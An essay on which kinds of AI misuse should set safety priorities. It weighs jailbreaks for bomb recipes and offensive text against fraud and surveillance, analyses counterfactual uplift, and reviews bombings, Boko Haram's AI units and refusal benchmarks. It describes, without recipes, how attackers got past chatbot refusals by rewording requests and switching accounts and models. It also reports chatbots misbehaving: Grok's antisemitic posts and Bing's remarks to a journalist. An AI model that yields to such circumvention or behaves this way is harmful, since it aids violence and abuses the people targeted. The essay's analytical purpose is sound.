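# Which AI misuse should set safety priorities: bomb recipes and offensive text, or cheaper fraud and surveillance

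## The dispute over which misuse matters

AI misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. The term covers very different cases. A curious user might talk a chatbot into giving instructions for a bomb, read them, and do nothing more. A fraudster might use a similar system to hold ten thousand conversations overnight, each tailored to what the target has posted online, and get money from some of those people by morning. The curious user could probably have found the bomb instructions with a search engine, even though they sound more alarming than the fraud. The fraudster would once have had to pay a great deal in wages for that many patient, well-researched conversations.

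Since chatbots became popular, public discussion of AI safety has relied on examples such as bomb recipes, racist poems and similar offensive text. Many critics think these are poor grounds for concern, but they disagree about what should replace them. Some writers defend the old examples for reasons that have little to do with bombs or poems.

### Terms

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to write replies. When connected to the right tools, it can also work as an agent that browses the web or runs code. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, describes how a model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, then goes through a shorter round of training in which people or other AI systems grade its answers. In that later round, developers teach the model to refuse certain kinds of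 request by rewarding it for declining them. Many developers also run separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model answers what its developer trained it to refuse.

Rescorla calls the safeguards on company-hosted models "modestly effective". Safeguards matter even less for open-weight models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who downloads one can retrain it to remove the refusals, and copies with the refusals already removed are easy to find.

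Misuse requires a person who intends harm. If a programmer connects a model to a company's live database and it deletes the records while trying to fix a bug, that is an accident, which Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, separates from misuse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their essay on AI as "normal technology" for the Knight First Amendment Institute, use "misalignment" for an AI system that acts against the intent of its developer or user, with no ill-intentioned person involved. Spending an hour getting a model to write an antisemitic poem is misuse, but if the model produces the same poem for a child who asked about rhyme, the fault lies in the system.

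Finally, a low-end example is a commonly used example of misuse that does limited direct damage or that people could easily carry out without AI. An offensive poem qualifies because one more poem does little damage. Pipe bombs kill people, but a recipe for one qualifies because people built them long before chatbots. Calling the recipe "low-end" is a judgment about how much the chatbot contributes, not about how serious bombs are.

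### How bomb recipes and racist verse became the stock examples

Concern about malicious use of AI predates ChatGPT. In 2019, OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 because it feared people might misuse it. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 let anyone, including reporters with no technical training, try to get around a model's rules for free.

Chatbots' restrictions helped determine which misuses people tried to elicit. A writer for Reason had never thought of asking ChatGPT for a bomb recipe until hearing that it would not provide one, which "felt like a challenge" (*The Night I Asked ChatGPT How To Build a Bomb*, 2024). Others evidently took the restrictions on racist output as a similar challenge. In December 2022, Scott Alexander described the contest between chatbot companies and journalists hunting for offensive quotes as an already familiar routine on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

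*It Was Smart for an AI* (Gaumond and Wittes, 2023), published on the legal-affairs site Lawfare, tested whether ChatGPT would write bigoted material despite its training, and was one of the more careful of these tests. At first ChatGPT mostly would not. When Eve Gaumond asked for a song called "She Was Smart for a Woman", it produced feminist anthems until the seventh request, when the lyrics described the woman as less clever than the men. By the next morning its verses ended on an uplifting note whatever she asked for. When she asked for a story about a German train driver in 1942, it wrote that he carried troops, supplies and possibly civilians, but did not mention Jews. About a month later Benjamin Wittes interviewed ChatGPT for a podcast, and its replies included assurances that it would not generate discriminatory content. Gaumond then repeated her experiments and obtained material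 about women, Jews and the Holocaust, one piece so offensive that the two declined to print it in full.

On 10 February 2023 a tester, Shira Eisenberg, drew vile text from ChatGPT, which a column in Communications of the ACM (2023) later reproduced. Within a week OpenAI published guidelines on how its chatbot should handle "tricky topics", and Fortune (2023) discussed them alongside a series of embarrassments at rival companies, including the Microsoft chatbot that told a New York Times journalist his wife didn't love him. The Microsoft case doesn't belong with the others, because the journalist was not trying to hurt anyone, and Rescorla classes it as a system misbehaving by itself. But a reader of the news that month would have met it and the vile text as a single story about chatbots out of control. Gizmodo, looking back after ChatGPT's first year, put racism and recipes for poison in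 the same sentence and concluded that the companies seemed unable to control what they had built.

Researchers' test sets repeated the same examples. AdvBench, a list of about 500 harmful requests that Andy Zou and colleagues released in 2023, includes many versions of the bomb request. In 2026, the software blogger aphyr still chose pipe-bomb instructions from a chatbot as shorthand for what AI companies pay to prevent.

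Bomb recipes and offensive text also stuck as examples of misuse because they are easy to show. A jailbroken reply fits in a screenshot, and the screenshot is enough evidence. A fraud committed with the help of a language model looks like any other fraud to the victim, and often to the police. Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how criminals and other hostile users actually employ AI, and point out that the best-known public database of AI incidents draws on news reports, so it reflects what journalists chose to cover.

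### Three questions that people run together

Someone who says that bomb recipes "don't matter" might mean that the recipes do no harm, that they are poor evidence of anything worse, or that they should not determine where money and effort go. Resolving one of these claims does little to resolve the others.

How much harm a recipe does depends on what its reader could have managed without the chatbot, a comparison that goes by the name of counterfactual uplift. Its value as evidence doesn't depend on that at all. If a tester opens a bank's vault with a hairpin and finds it empty, the bank has lost nothing and still has a problem with its vault. (Whether it also has a problem with its *other* vaults is harder to say, and a good deal of the argument about chatbots is really about that.)

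People who accept the same evidence can still disagree about where to spend money. Gaumond and Wittes found that a determined user could get past ChatGPT's refusals with relative ease, and thought this should be "a bit of a red flag for OpenAI". Narayanan and Kapoor also think that refusals break easily, but they conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message to obtain passwords or money. The steps include reading social media profiles, choosing a target and writing a persuasive email, and none of them is malicious by itself. A model that receives only the request for the email cannot tell a phisher from a marketing department. They would therefore put the effort into email filters, browser protections and staff training, which work the same way whoever or whatever wrote the message. Rescorla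 gives similar advice, partly because a capable attacker can avoid refusals by using an open-weight model.

The phishing case also shows that the stock examples are limited as tests. A model that declines every bomb request could still help a fraudster a great deal, because the wording of a bomb request usually makes its purpose plain, while the separate tasks in a fraud can look like ordinary office work.

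### Four positions

The most dismissive view is that the examples are trivial and so is the worry. *Reason* supports this view with an experiment. Its writer spent more than an hour coaxing bomb instructions out of ChatGPT, then found a guide through Google in under five minutes, without having to wonder whether a chatbot had invented the details. The article argues that pundits had met a new way of getting at old information and were "mistaking it for an actual new source of information". This is a strong argument about the chatbot tested, but the article limits its claim to chatbots "at this point at least" and tests them only as a substitute for a search engine. The experiment has no bearing on fraudsters, who can use a chatbot, but not a search engine, to hold conversations with ten thousand strangers.

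Others agree that bomb recipes matter little, but argue that people should worry about crime and surveillance that used to cost too much. The blogger aphyr argues that AI lowers the unit cost of "targeted, high-touch attacks", and imagines a scammer using a model to phone every patient in a set of stolen health records, pose as the doctor's office and ask for payment for a visit that really happened. Carlini (2025) makes the fullest case for this argument in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, systemic harms such as mass surveillance, discrimination and the erosion of trust become far more important than catastrophic ones.

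Hardly anyone seems to hold this position in its pure form. Aphyr also warns that a model has to give usable bioweapon instructions only once. Narayanan and Kapoor do not call bomb recipes trivial, and their list of systemic harms extends well beyond crime to include job losses and inequality. Their ranking is also conditional, and people who expect AI to become vastly more capable than its makers reject the condition.

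Other writers defend the low-end examples as stand-ins. Gaumond and Wittes write that getting ChatGPT to be hateful is "just a stand-in" for getting it to break OpenAI's other rules. If they could make it express hatred of Jews, somebody could presumably make it encourage suicide or explain how to build a bomb. They also had a direct reason for concern, since plenty of bigots would enjoy mass-producing hate speech. Their inference is fairly modest, from one rule to another in the same product. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, makes a much broader one. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, which it published, treats the misbehaviour of present systems as an early sign that developers will be unable to control far more powerful ones. Alexander's essay similarly asks readers who care nothing about offensive chatbots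 to notice that the companies could not stop them. A person can accept the modest inference and doubt the broader one. Getting past a rule against racist verse shows something about how well a company enforces its rules, but an AI system that pursues its own aims would be a different sort of failure, with no user trying to cause it.

The remaining view is that rare catastrophes outweigh all other misuse. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, is its most prominent advocate in the industry. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO says jailbreaking AI systems could become a matter of life* quotes him predicting that within two or three years models might do very dangerous things in science and biology, "and then a jailbreak could be life or death". In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei writes that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is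 unclear whether it has the maturity to wield it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), summarizing the essay, lists biological agents and weapons systems among the things he expects such AI to be able to produce. The argument is that jailbreaks will matter enormously once models can do greater harm, even if the jailbreaks of 2023 did no damage.

Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most-cited scientists, is blunter about the ranking. In The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, he says he had trouble sleeping for fear that an AI would engineer a lethal pathogen, and that he knew of nothing close to it "in terms of the scale of danger". He describes the AI doing this to eliminate humanity, which sounds more like misalignment than misuse. People often cite this fear together with Amodei's, but better refusals would address only Amodei's, because it involves a person jailbreaking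 a model to do harm.

Bengio's frequent collaborator Yann LeCun, who was then running AI research at Meta, found talk of existential risk ridiculous. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) advises against dismissing the nightmare scenarios or letting them distract people from harms already under way, such as racist policing. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that multiplying a guessed probability of AI catastrophe by an enormous loss gives policymakers little to work with, because the estimates rest on neither a record of similar past events nor a precise model, and forecasters' numbers differ by orders of magnitude. They still take biological weapons seriously, but would stop attackers at the point of buying materials or ordering DNA, a check that does not depend on whether a chatbot refused to help.

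## Bomb recipes and what a chatbot adds

Reason's writer timed ChatGPT against Google, and Google was much faster. Most stories about chatbots and bombs include no such comparison. They report that a model gave instructions and leave readers to assume that the instructions made a difference. Counterfactual uplift is how much more likely or severe a harm becomes when a person uses the AI system instead of the best alternative available to them. That alternative, called the baseline, might be a search engine, a printed manual or a relative who served in the army.

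### Choosing a baseline

Much of the disagreement about uplift is about the baseline. Suppose someone with no help has a 10% chance of working out how to build some device, and that a search engine raises the chance to 50% and a chatbot to 70%. The chatbot adds 60 percentage points compared with no help, but 20 compared with the search engine. A tester who coaxes instructions out of a chatbot and publishes a shocked article about it is in effect comparing the chatbot with no help, even though almost everyone who owns a phone can use a search engine.

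The baseline also depends on the person. A chemistry graduate might learn nothing from a reply that would save a fifteen-year-old several weeks. A model's uplift therefore varies by kind of user and kind of harm, and an average over all of them could hide the few cases that matter.

Uplift is harder to attribute to any one product when the baseline includes other AI systems. If three companies offer equally helpful chatbots, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change nothing, because users would switch to a competitor's. Withdrawing all three would send everyone back to the search engine. The three products together therefore provide 20 points of uplift, even though none provides any by itself. Antonia Juelich, a Cambridge researcher who interviewed former fighters of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram about their use of AI, describes the practical consequence in the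 Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). She says strong safeguards at one company don't make society safer if other companies don't bother.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned the comparison into a six-step procedure. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the "normal technology" essay, both worked on the paper. The procedure assesses the "marginal risk" of open-weight models, which is the extra risk of misuse they bring relative to older technologies, company-hosted models or some other reference point. The same steps work for any chatbot.

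An analyst who applied it to pipe bombs would first name the threat precisely, for example a lone man with no training and a few hundred dollars. She would then find out how often such men manage to bomb something without AI, and what already stops them, such as shopkeepers who report odd purchases or relatives who call the police. She would do this before looking for evidence that a chatbot gets them further than they would get anyway. She would then ask how easily the police, the shopkeepers and the AI companies could adapt, and finally write down her assumptions, including how good next year's models will be.

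Kapoor and colleagues checked seven analyses of misuse against the six steps and judged six of them incomplete, though they add that an incomplete analysis can still be right. The procedure can also find added risk. They concluded that open-weight image models already posed a considerable marginal risk of nonconsensual sexual images of real people, because the models let non-experts do what had once taken skill with Photoshop and because no good defence was in sight.

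### "You can just google it"

The usual argument against worrying about bomb recipes is short, but it needs three premises to show that chatbots add little harm. The first is that the information is already public. The second is that information isn't the bottleneck, the step that most limits whether a harmful plan succeeds. The third is that very few people want to bomb anyone, so even a large change in what each of them can do adds little harm overall.

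The public availability of bomb recipes is a good reason not to worry about a chatbot that recites them, but a weaker reason not to worry about one that troubleshoots. Public sources include chemistry textbooks, guides on obscure forums, and web pages with errors that would kill anyone who followed them. Someone who finds all of these still has to decide which to believe. He then has to work out why his own attempt failed, and a web page can't diagnose that for him. A chatbot will at least try, though its answer may be wrong.

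A numerical example helps explain the claim about bottlenecks. To succeed, each of 1,000 would-be bombers has to acquire the know-how, get the materials, carry out the plan without bungling it, and escape detection until the attack. If the chances of doing these are 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and they are independent, the chance of doing all four is 0.018, which gives 18 attacks. These numbers are invented, and only the relations between them matter.

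| Situation | Know-how | Materials | Execution | Escaping detection | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 18 |
| Chatbot improves know-how | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | about 25 |
| Same, but chat logs help the police | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | about 19 |
| Chatbot improves know-how and execution | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | about 34 |
| Know-how already common, no chatbot | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | about 34 |
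| Know-how already common, with chatbot | 0.99 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | about 36 |

In the top row, know-how is the easiest of the four steps, so the dismissive argument is right that it is not the bottleneck. Improving it to 0.7 still produces seven more attacks, a rise of 40%, because the chances multiply. Raising any one of them by 40% raises the total by 40%, however small the others are.

Different attackers fail at different steps. Some of the 1,000 have the materials and the nerve and lack only the knowledge, and a chatbot can help them even if they are a minority. People who say that information isn't the bottleneck may be treating attackers as if they were a factory, where speeding up any machine except the slowest does nothing for output.

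A chatbot would add very little if almost everyone who tries could already get the know-how. If their chance of getting it were already 0.95, raising it to 0.99 would add fewer than two attacks. But this assumes that nearly all of these people can get the information in a form they can use, which is a stronger claim than that it is somewhere on the internet. Without that assumption, the claim about bottlenecks isn't enough to show that a chatbot adds little.

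The independence assumption is questionable, and relaxing it helps those who dismiss the risk from bomb recipes. A person who can't find or follow a recipe may also be bad at everything else an attack requires. If the 200 people who owe their know-how to the chatbot have only half the usual chance of carrying out the plan, they add between three and four attacks instead of seven. A would-be bomber who never learns to build a bomb might also attack in another way, since many attackers in recent decades used knives or drove vehicles into crowds, which takes no recipe. Counting bombs would then overstate how much harm the chatbot added.

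The row with chat logs also shows fewer extra attacks. If would-be bombers leave records that lead police to them, and their chance of escaping detection drops from 0.4 to 0.3, nearly all of the extra attacks disappear. At about 0.29, all of them do. This estimate also needs a baseline, because search engines and phone companies keep records too. Chat logs make a difference only if they reveal more than those records or reach the police sooner. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, its developer can't monitor how they use it.

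If attacks in the example occur independently, a yearly count that averages 18 will reach 25 or more by chance in about one year out of fifteen. Even a 40% increase would therefore be hard to recognise from a single year's total, and real bombings are rarer than in the example. The small number of attackers is reassuring, but it is also a reason not to expect crime statistics to settle the matter.

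### Las Vegas, Palm Springs, New Delhi

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The blast slightly injured seven people and barely damaged the hotel (Fortune, *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan*, 2025). Police found that he had asked ChatGPT how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to get a phone without identifying himself. Sheriff Kevin McMahill called this a "game changer" and said it was the first case he knew of on US soil in which someone used ChatGPT to help build a device (CBS News, *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him information already on the internet and had warned him against illegal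 activities.

OpenAI replied with the you-can-google-it argument, which looks fairly strong in this case. Livelsberger had deployed twice to Afghanistan as a Green Beret, so he started with far more relevant knowledge than most people. One of his questions was whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. When the police gave their account, officials had not established what set off the explosion or finished examining his laptop, phone and watch. They also could not know what he would have done if ChatGPT had refused. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) found that experts disagreed about whether the chatbot's part in the plan was a reason for concern.

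The explosion in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025 was much worse. Guy Bartkus drove a car bomb to a fertility clinic, killing himself, injuring numerous people and destroying the building. Records from an AI chat application show that nearly four months earlier he had researched how to make powerful explosions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. Prosecutors say the arrested man, Daniel Park, shared Bartkus's belief that people should not exist. They allege that Park shipped him about 180 pounds of a chemical used in explosives, stayed with him for two weeks while they were "running experiments" in a garage, and paid for another 90 pounds of the chemical days before the attack.

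If the allegations are right, Bartkus had a supplier, a collaborator and months to practise. A chatbot may still have saved him time or suggested an approach. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) reports that, according to the complaint, investigators thought the chemical Park supplied could have been in the bomb but that this could not be "conclusively established". So the public evidence doesn't firmly connect what Bartkus asked the chatbot about with what exploded in May.

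The deadliest and most complicated case is a car bomb that killed 11 people near the Red Fort in New Delhi on 10 November 2025. India's National Investigation Agency later filed a 7,500-page charge sheet against ten people whom it links to an offshoot of al-Qaeda, including the alleged main perpetrator, Umer Un Nabi, a doctor who died in the blast. The agency says that another of the accused, Jasir Bilal Wani, learned about bomb designs, rockets and explosive mixtures from YouTube tutorials and ChatGPT. The Week's *Were ChatGPT, YouTube used for Delhi Red Fort blast?* (2026) quotes the agency calling this the "democratisation of terror technology".

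The Pioneer's *NIA chargesheets 10 in Red Fort car bomb blast case* (2026) ties Wani's use of ChatGPT and YouTube to research on rockets and explosive mixtures, and mentions the remains of experimental devices in forests in Jammu and Kashmir. Some coverage, such as a photo caption in McElroy (2026), *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, in The National, describes ChatGPT as having helped bring about the attack itself. Wani's research into mixtures might have contributed to the car bomb that killed 11 people, but these accounts don't establish that it did.

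The group had plenty of other help. Some of its alleged members were medical professionals. The group owned a handbook by al-Qaeda's branch in the Arabian Peninsula, according to The Hitavada's *Red Fort car blast NIA chargesheet exposes self-radicalisation module operating in India* (2026). Singh's *Red Fort blast* (2026) reports that the agency says the group arrived at its explosives by trial and error. A special court accepted the charge sheet in August 2026, which allows the case to proceed but doesn't mean the court has found any of these claims to be true.

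A case would seriously weaken the dismissive argument if an isolated person with no skills, partner or manual had built a working bomb because a chatbot walked him through it. None of these three cases comes close. Taken at face value, the nearest is a June 2025 incident described in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025). A man arrested for throwing a homemade bomb onto subway tracks in New York said that he had "used AI" to help make it. His statement is the only evidence for this in Wells's account.

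In Las Vegas and Palm Springs, chat records helped investigators reconstruct the plan only after the explosion. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that it can disable accounts and work with law enforcement when it detects misuse, so it may well use logs to stop some plots that never make the news.

### Counting plots

Single cases can mislead in either direction, so researchers have started to collect them. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, and analyses twelve violent plots in which chatbots helped the attackers. The dataset covers help with preparing violence rather than AI-made propaganda, which has been studied more. Analysts at the publication Militant Wire, cited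 by the German broadcaster DW, saw "a notable rise" during 2025 in extremists using AI to plan, research and prepare attacks.

Eleven plots in nearly two years, on two continents, supports the premise that attackers are few, though this counts only known cases and the true number is higher by an unknown amount. The rise in cases is harder to interpret. Wells predicted it in September 2025 because hundreds of millions of people were taking up chatbots and many were using them in place of search engines. If half of all young men look things up with a chatbot, about half of the plots by young men should feature one, even if it helps them no more than an encyclopaedia would. The rise could mean that AI is making terrorists more capable, or only that terrorists are taking up chatbots as other people are. Telling which is true requires evidence of what the chatbot contributed to each plot, and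 court papers seldom include it.

Wells, a former head of research at the UN's counter-terrorism directorate, looked for such evidence and found little. None of the public cases he examined seemed to involve a capability the attacker would have struggled to get by other means. The cases included Las Vegas, New York and a stabbing at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, by a 16-year-old who had used AI to prepare and to draft his manifesto. Wells calls the adoption of AI by terrorists "largely ad hoc and experimental". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Subrahmanian (2026) similarly forecasts that AI will lower barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning but won't transform terrorism overnight.

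Efficiency gains could increase the number of attacks even if a chatbot gives terrorists no new capability. In the table, the chatbot helped some people complete a step that others were already completing, and the number of attacks rose by 40%. Uplift depends on what particular terrorists manage to do, rather than on what is possible for terrorists as a class. Cases like Wells's are limited evidence of that because they come from public reporting on a handful of plots.

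### Boko Haram's AI units

The best evidence that terrorists get practical value from chatbots comes from northeast Nigeria. Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, and the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published her study in July 2026. The interviewees said the group used AI a great deal. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both major factions had set up specialist units to query the models, manage accounts and paid subscriptions, and pass advice to commanders. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to send their questions up the chain. The products the interviewees named included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

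Foreign operatives, some with links to Islamic State, came to the camps to teach selected commanders. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The trainers brought laptops and explained how to word requests and get past refusals. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, the AI teams had between five and 20 people, who would try another model if one refused.

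Former members said AI had helped them make more powerful explosives, maintain stolen weapons better and find a way to get motorcycles across the trenches around fortified bases. One told Juelich, according to the Washington Examiner, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." Another recalled a battle in which the group sent 200 fighters and lost 60, and said AI had taught them that "it sometimes makes sense to only send 20".

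These first-hand claims about uplift bear directly on the premise that information isn't the bottleneck. Much of the help was with execution. In the table, a chatbot that improved execution as well as know-how raised the total from 18 attacks to about 34. That row might be realistic for a group like Boko Haram, which already had weapons, explosives and thousands of square miles to practise in. A lone man in a garage, the usual example when people argue that bomb recipes can be googled anyway, might get the same advice and have no way of using it.

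It is less clear how much to make of the interviews. The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, as HSToday notes, and Juelich does not claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Former fighters may be right that the bombs got bigger after they began asking a chatbot but wrong about the cause, especially since foreign trainers were visiting during the same years. The trainers also change the baseline for judging what the chatbot added, because foreign experts are a better alternative to a chatbot than a search engine is. But the chatbot is still available when a weapon jams after the experts have left. One former member said that whenever they did not clearly understand something, "they would ask the AI".

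Juelich's report, as ASIS International quotes it, describes improvements in recruitment, intelligence, procurement and communications that reinforced one another and made coordinated drone attacks possible when no single improvement would have been enough. This is consistent with how probabilities multiply. If an attack requires four steps and each becomes 20% more likely to succeed, the number of successful attacks roughly doubles. The quoted description doesn't cover what the same group would have managed with four improvements from another source. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises Juelich as saying that AI may currently help only with planning attacks and troubleshooting.

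Wells inferred slow adoption from public cases and visible propaganda, but most of the use that Juelich documents dates from 2024, a year before Wells wrote. Boko Haram's factions were running AI units while the published evidence suggested scattered experiments. Wells's finding about adoption therefore looks wrong, at least for this group, but his finding about capabilities that terrorists could not get otherwise still holds. A tool can spread quickly through an organisation simply because it is convenient.

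Boko Haram may not be unusual. Rafael Kahan (2026) writes on the Israeli news site ynet that Boko Haram, the Houthis in Yemen and other groups got around safeguards and used language models to make weapons, plan attacks and operate military equipment. The article cites Juelich's study and a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, for this claim. Juelich thinks public discussion has focused too much on chemical and biological catastrophes and has overlooked what she calls the "operational middle ground", where AI acts as an assistant that helps with one mundane obstacle after another.

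### Why criminals moved faster

Wells compares terrorists with organised criminals, who adopted generative AI sooner and have used it more successfully. Criminals have used it for fraud with faked voices and faces, for sexual images of children and for hacking that used to require more skill. They also buy and sell models without safeguards. Terrorist groups, by his account, often tried a use once and didn't repeat it. In 2024 Islamic State's branch in Khorasan, the region around Afghanistan, used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks, but the method never became standard, even for propaganda.

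He considers several explanations, but none fully satisfies him. Ideology may hold some terrorists back, whereas criminals are pragmatic. Lack of money or skill is a poor explanation, since many of the tools are free and easy to use. Rigid hierarchies might slow a group like al-Qaeda, but long-established criminal organisations have hierarchies too, and they adapted. The tools also seem to suit terrorists. Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke, in an essay for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cite a theory that violent extremists choose technologies that are cheap, simple, portable and openly sold, which roughly describes a chatbot on a phone.

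The work itself may explain part of the difference between fraudsters and bombers. A persuasive message is most of what a fraudster needs, and a model can write one. A bomber who gets text from a model still has to carry out a long physical process, and he can fail at every step. A fraudster also learns within a week whether a new script brings in money, and can easily change it and try again. Someone building explosives gets fewer attempts, and a confident error from the chatbot may kill him. If this explanation is right, the difference will persist even if terrorists' attitudes to technology change, although it should narrow wherever a group, like Boko Haram, is large enough to practise.

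The comparison is less reliable than it looks because militants' use of AI is harder to detect than criminals' use. Victims of AI-assisted crime complain, but when a militant gets good advice about a motorcycle, outsiders see nothing they could connect with a chatbot. Boko Haram's AI units would have counted as evidence that AI helps militants if anyone had known of them in 2025.

### What tests of chatbots measure

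Uplift is hard to see in real attacks, but several organisations have tested chatbots directly by posing as extremists and recording the responses. In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published research on whether chatbots would help people plan mass shootings and other violence. According to the ICCT analysis, the research found that most would support extremist actors, even for plainly nefarious purposes.

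Tech Against Terrorism, which works with technology companies to keep terrorists off their platforms, ran a larger exercise with prompts from real terrorism cases. The reported results differ. According to ASIS International, models refused 57% of the time. ICCT describes a test of 27 models in which a third gave responses that would help terrorist activities. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported in October 2026 that three in five models had failed. Some of the difference arises because a refusal rate is a share of prompts and a failure rate is a share of models. A model can fail a safety test by answering a minority of the prompts, so a report that three in five models failed doesn't mean that three in five requests for help with terrorism succeed.

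These figures measure a chatbot's willingness to answer, which is useful particularly for comparing companies, because some models evidently refuse much more than others. They don't measure uplift, which depends on whether the reply was correct, whether the person could have found the same information elsewhere as quickly, and whether they could have acted on it. Reason's small experiment had a baseline, but the published summaries of the big benchmarks report none. A better design would give some people a chatbot and others only the internet, and have experts grade each group's plans. Researchers have run trials of this kind for biological weapons.

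Tests of willingness can easily make chatbots look more dangerous than they are, but they can also make them look safer. A tester who sends each prompt once and records a refusal has simulated an attacker who gives up after one try. Boko Haram's units rephrased requests, moved between accounts, tried other companies' models and called their foreign trainers when they got stuck. If a model refuses 57% of the time and an attacker makes three independent attempts, the chance that it refuses all three is about 19%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse a close copy of it. But an attacker with six products to choose from needs only one with weak safeguards.

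Safeguards may have improved since the period that Juelich's interviewees described, as the AI companies maintain, and she doesn't assess whether the same methods would work on current models. She argues that developers should test against the trained groups they are likely to face, which "share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back". Such a test would measure refusals better than the existing benchmarks do. It would still need a comparison group with a search engine and a manual to measure how much the chatbot added.

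## Racist poems and when text itself does harm

Gaumond asked ChatGPT for a sexist song and eventually got one. She could have written it faster herself, and she was its only reader until she and Wittes published an article about it. People who think offensive text is a weak reason to worry about AI rely on these facts. It is hard to name a victim when the only reader of a racist poem is the person who requested it and could have written it.

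In one respect, this argument is stronger than the one about bomb recipes, because a poem that stays on one person's screen usually does no harm, while a recipe can lead to an explosion even if only one person reads it. But the argument works only for output like that poem, and plenty of harmful output is different.

### Four ways that output can do harm

Text can harm the person who reads it. Whether the user asked for it matters most here, because an adult who asks for a racist joke has accepted the risk of reading one, while a child who asked about rhyme and is shown one has not. But a request doesn't always justify providing the text, since a suicidal person may ask for the text that would harm him most.

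Once someone publishes the text, it can also harm the people it names, who didn't request it. This is ordinary defamation or harassment, both of which long predate chatbots. The user could have written the insult himself, which reduces the AI's contribution but not the harm to the target.

Some text does harm only in volume, and only if it reaches people. Most people can ignore one abusive message, but few can ignore four hundred a day. Ten million racist poems on one man's hard drive harm nobody, while a few thousand posts can make a small forum unusable. The argument that the user could have written the text himself is weakest here, because someone who could write one poem could not write a hundred thousand.

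Finally, some material does harm by existing, even if its maker never shows it to anyone. The main examples are sexual images of children and of real people who did not consent. People give two reasons for this view. One is that a realistic file can leak or be used for blackmail, which is a prediction about publication. The other is that making the image wrongs the person in it, even if she never finds out. Storing the file securely would ease the first concern but not the second.

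The European Union has sided with the broader view. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the prohibition that came into force on 2 December 2026. It covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent "for that generation or manipulation". The ban applies even if nobody publishes the images. Another clause bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

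### Tay

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it 16 hours later. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, reports that Tay had denied the Holocaust and praised Hitler, among other things. This happened at least partly because Microsoft had designed Tay to repeat what users told it and had apparently not added a filter for racist labels or common swear words.

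The dismissive argument applies to nearly all of Tay's offensive posts. Users worked to elicit them and in some cases had effectively written them, and many people on Twitter were already posting the same things unaided. But Tay posted in public, and one of its tweets called the game developer Zoe Quinn a "whore". Quinn had already received a lot of online abuse, so one more insult from a malfunctioning bot probably added little. Quinn was still a victim who had done nothing to prompt the tweet, and concluded that designers who don't ask "how could this be used to hurt someone" have failed.

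### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. Users can tag it in a post, often to ask whether a claim is true, and it replies in public. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI changed Grok's instructions over the 4 July weekend in 2025, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 8 July the account linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism, named Hitler as the best person to deal with the supposed problem, and wrote approvingly of camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler".

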